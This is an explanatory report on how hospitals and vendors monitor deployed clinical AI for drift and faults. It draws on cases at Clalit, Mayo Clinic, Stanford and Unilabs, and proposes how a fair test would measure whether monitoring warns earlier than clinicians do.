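At Clalit in Israel, an automatic check picked up the effect of the new LDH test kit before clinicians did, but it was checking the AI's inputs rather than its outputs. The AI ranks chronically ill patients by their risk of hospital admission so that nurses know whom to follow up first. A nurse working through the list could not have told that some scores were slightly wrong.

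The errors were also very small. Noori and colleagues estimated that after 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one point. A change that small would probably not have been visible on a chart of the scores either. The laboratory staff knew about the new kit in March, so they could have alerted the AI team months before the monitor did.

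Two mammography faults described earlier did show up in the flag rate: the jumps after the Aberdeen software upgrades and the badly set thresholds in the London silent run. But clinicians were not using the AI's results in either case, so they could not have noticed the faults first.

### What hospital programmes have found

The Mayo Clinic has the closest thing to a documented case of monitoring that gave the first warning. Cook and colleagues look after 17 imaging algorithms there that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed the radiologists' reports.

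Cook and colleagues' team now receives automatic emails about technical failures, checks trends every week and reviews each algorithm once a year. When two algorithms' weekly runs fell to zero, the drop appeared both in their control charts and in a weekly email of run counts. Cook and colleagues say they can now find such problems proactively. They do not report how long the two algorithms had been idle or whether a radiologist had already complained, so it is unknown whether monitoring found the problem before clinicians did, or how much earlier.

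Missing runs are also much easier to detect than a change in what an AI returns. The two algorithms average about 29 and 32 runs a week, so a week with none is practically impossible by chance. This check is slower for rarely used algorithms. One Mayo algorithm averages only three runs a week, so about one normal week in 20 would have none. The team would need two empty weeks in a row to be confident that something was wrong.

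The specialists who prepare images with Mayo's model for outlining arteries in the head and neck reported many of its failures before the annual review linked the failures to new scanners. When the model produced no output, they had to start from scratch, and their median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%.

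*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a programme in active use, at Stanford Health Care, organised around system integrity, performance and impact. The monitoring is designed to prompt specific actions when an AI does not behave as intended, and to inform decisions to update, modify or retire a system. This matters because an early alarm does not protect patients if the hospital responds no sooner than it would have to a complaint.

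The diagnostics company Unilabs monitors AI on a similar scale to Mayo. Its clinical lead for AI, Geraldine Dean, has built a monitoring framework for 15 active products, according to *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post about a March 2026 webinar with her. The post is from deepc, which sells a platform for radiology AI. Luis and colleagues describe the framework as covering both technical reliability and how readers interact with the AI.

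Vendors have data from many more hospitals. *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) tracked a commercial mammography AI for a year across 303,222 examinations at 66 US sites. At each of the AI's three possible thresholds, the share of examinations flagged each month varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The abstract appears on the website of DeepHealth, which sells AI for breast screening.

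A year of stable outputs helps a hospital or vendor set a chart's limits, but it doesn't show how quickly the chart would detect a fault. A fault at a single site could also be missed in the pooled figures. If the sites were equally busy and the flag rate at one doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.15 percentage points.

It is hard to find a documented case in which a chart of the AI's outputs raised an alarm before the clinicians using it complained, perhaps partly because few hospitals have such charts.

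### What radiologists do now

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, because many of their projects were still in early testing. The interviewees' most common method was to review old cases by hand and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. Only one interviewee described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports.

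Statistical monitoring was rare among the radiologists interviewed. Four thought methods without a reference standard could be a useful supplement, and one suggested watching the distribution of the AI's outputs. These interviews probably overstate how common monitoring was elsewhere, because the researchers chose radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'.

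The interviews also show why complaints are a poor record of what clinicians notice. Some systems have a button for recording agreement or disagreement with the AI, but busy radiologists may not press it. One interviewee said users "often click the errors rather than the normals". Another said the vendor had not set up any way to give feedback, so a radiologist using that system could notice a fault without leaving a record of it.

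Practice has advanced since 2024, but probably not enough. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that most deployed radiology AI systems still lack robust performance monitoring. In a hospital without monitoring, clinicians are the first to notice a fault, if anyone does. Any count of who noticed first in published cases is therefore biased towards clinicians, and it also leaves out faults that nobody found.

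For generative AI, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. That is a good reason to monitor these systems, but it does not show that monitoring would detect problems sooner.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would record two dates for every fault and calculate

lead time = date of the first clinician's report − date of the first alarm

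A positive result means that monitoring detected the fault before clinicians did. The test should also record when the fault began, because a chart that takes three months to raise an alarm is not much use, even if clinicians take four months to notice the fault.

The hospital would have to choose its charts and limits in advance and run them live, to avoid the hindsight in the sepsis calculation. Clinicians should not see the alarms, since an alarm could prompt them to report a problem they had not noticed. A separate safety team would see every alarm and step in if patients were at risk. If the team stepped in ten days after an alarm and no clinician had yet reported the fault, the lead time would be at least ten days.

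Clinicians would need a quick way to report problems, because comparing the monitoring chart with a complaint form that nobody uses would overstate the chart's performance.

The test also has to count false alarms, since a monitor that raised an alarm every day would warn before almost every complaint. Independent reviewers should decide which alarms and clinicians' reports point to a real fault, without knowing whether each came from the monitor or a clinician. They should also check random samples of cases for faults that both the monitor and the clinicians missed.

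A comparison of monitoring with clinicians should include faults that only one of them found. Suppose both find eight faults, monitoring alone finds two, and clinicians alone find ten. If monitoring finds the shared eight a week earlier, an analysis of only those eight would make it look excellent, even though it missed ten of the 20 faults.

Lead time matters because it can protect patients, though early warning of a harmless change in case mix would not. If the example clinic's specificity fell from 90% to 80%, an alarm two weeks before clinicians noticed would spare about 100 women a false flag, provided the clinic acted on it at once.

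A single hospital would struggle to collect enough shifts to test whether monitoring warns first. If each AI system has one real shift every two years, a hospital with five systems would need ten years to see 25 shifts, while a network with 50 systems would need one year. To show convincingly that monitoring usually warns first, it would have to detect at least 18 of those 25 shifts before clinicians noticed them.

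Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting faults in a reader study. They could ask radiologists to read stored X-rays with an AI's help over several weeks, as Luis and colleagues did, and secretly switch the AI to a faulty version partway through. They could then compare when the readers reported a problem with when a chart of the same outputs raised an alarm. No patient would be at risk. But readers who know they are in a study may check the AI more carefully than they would on a busy shift, so the test would probably underestimate how much earlier monitoring would warn in everyday practice.
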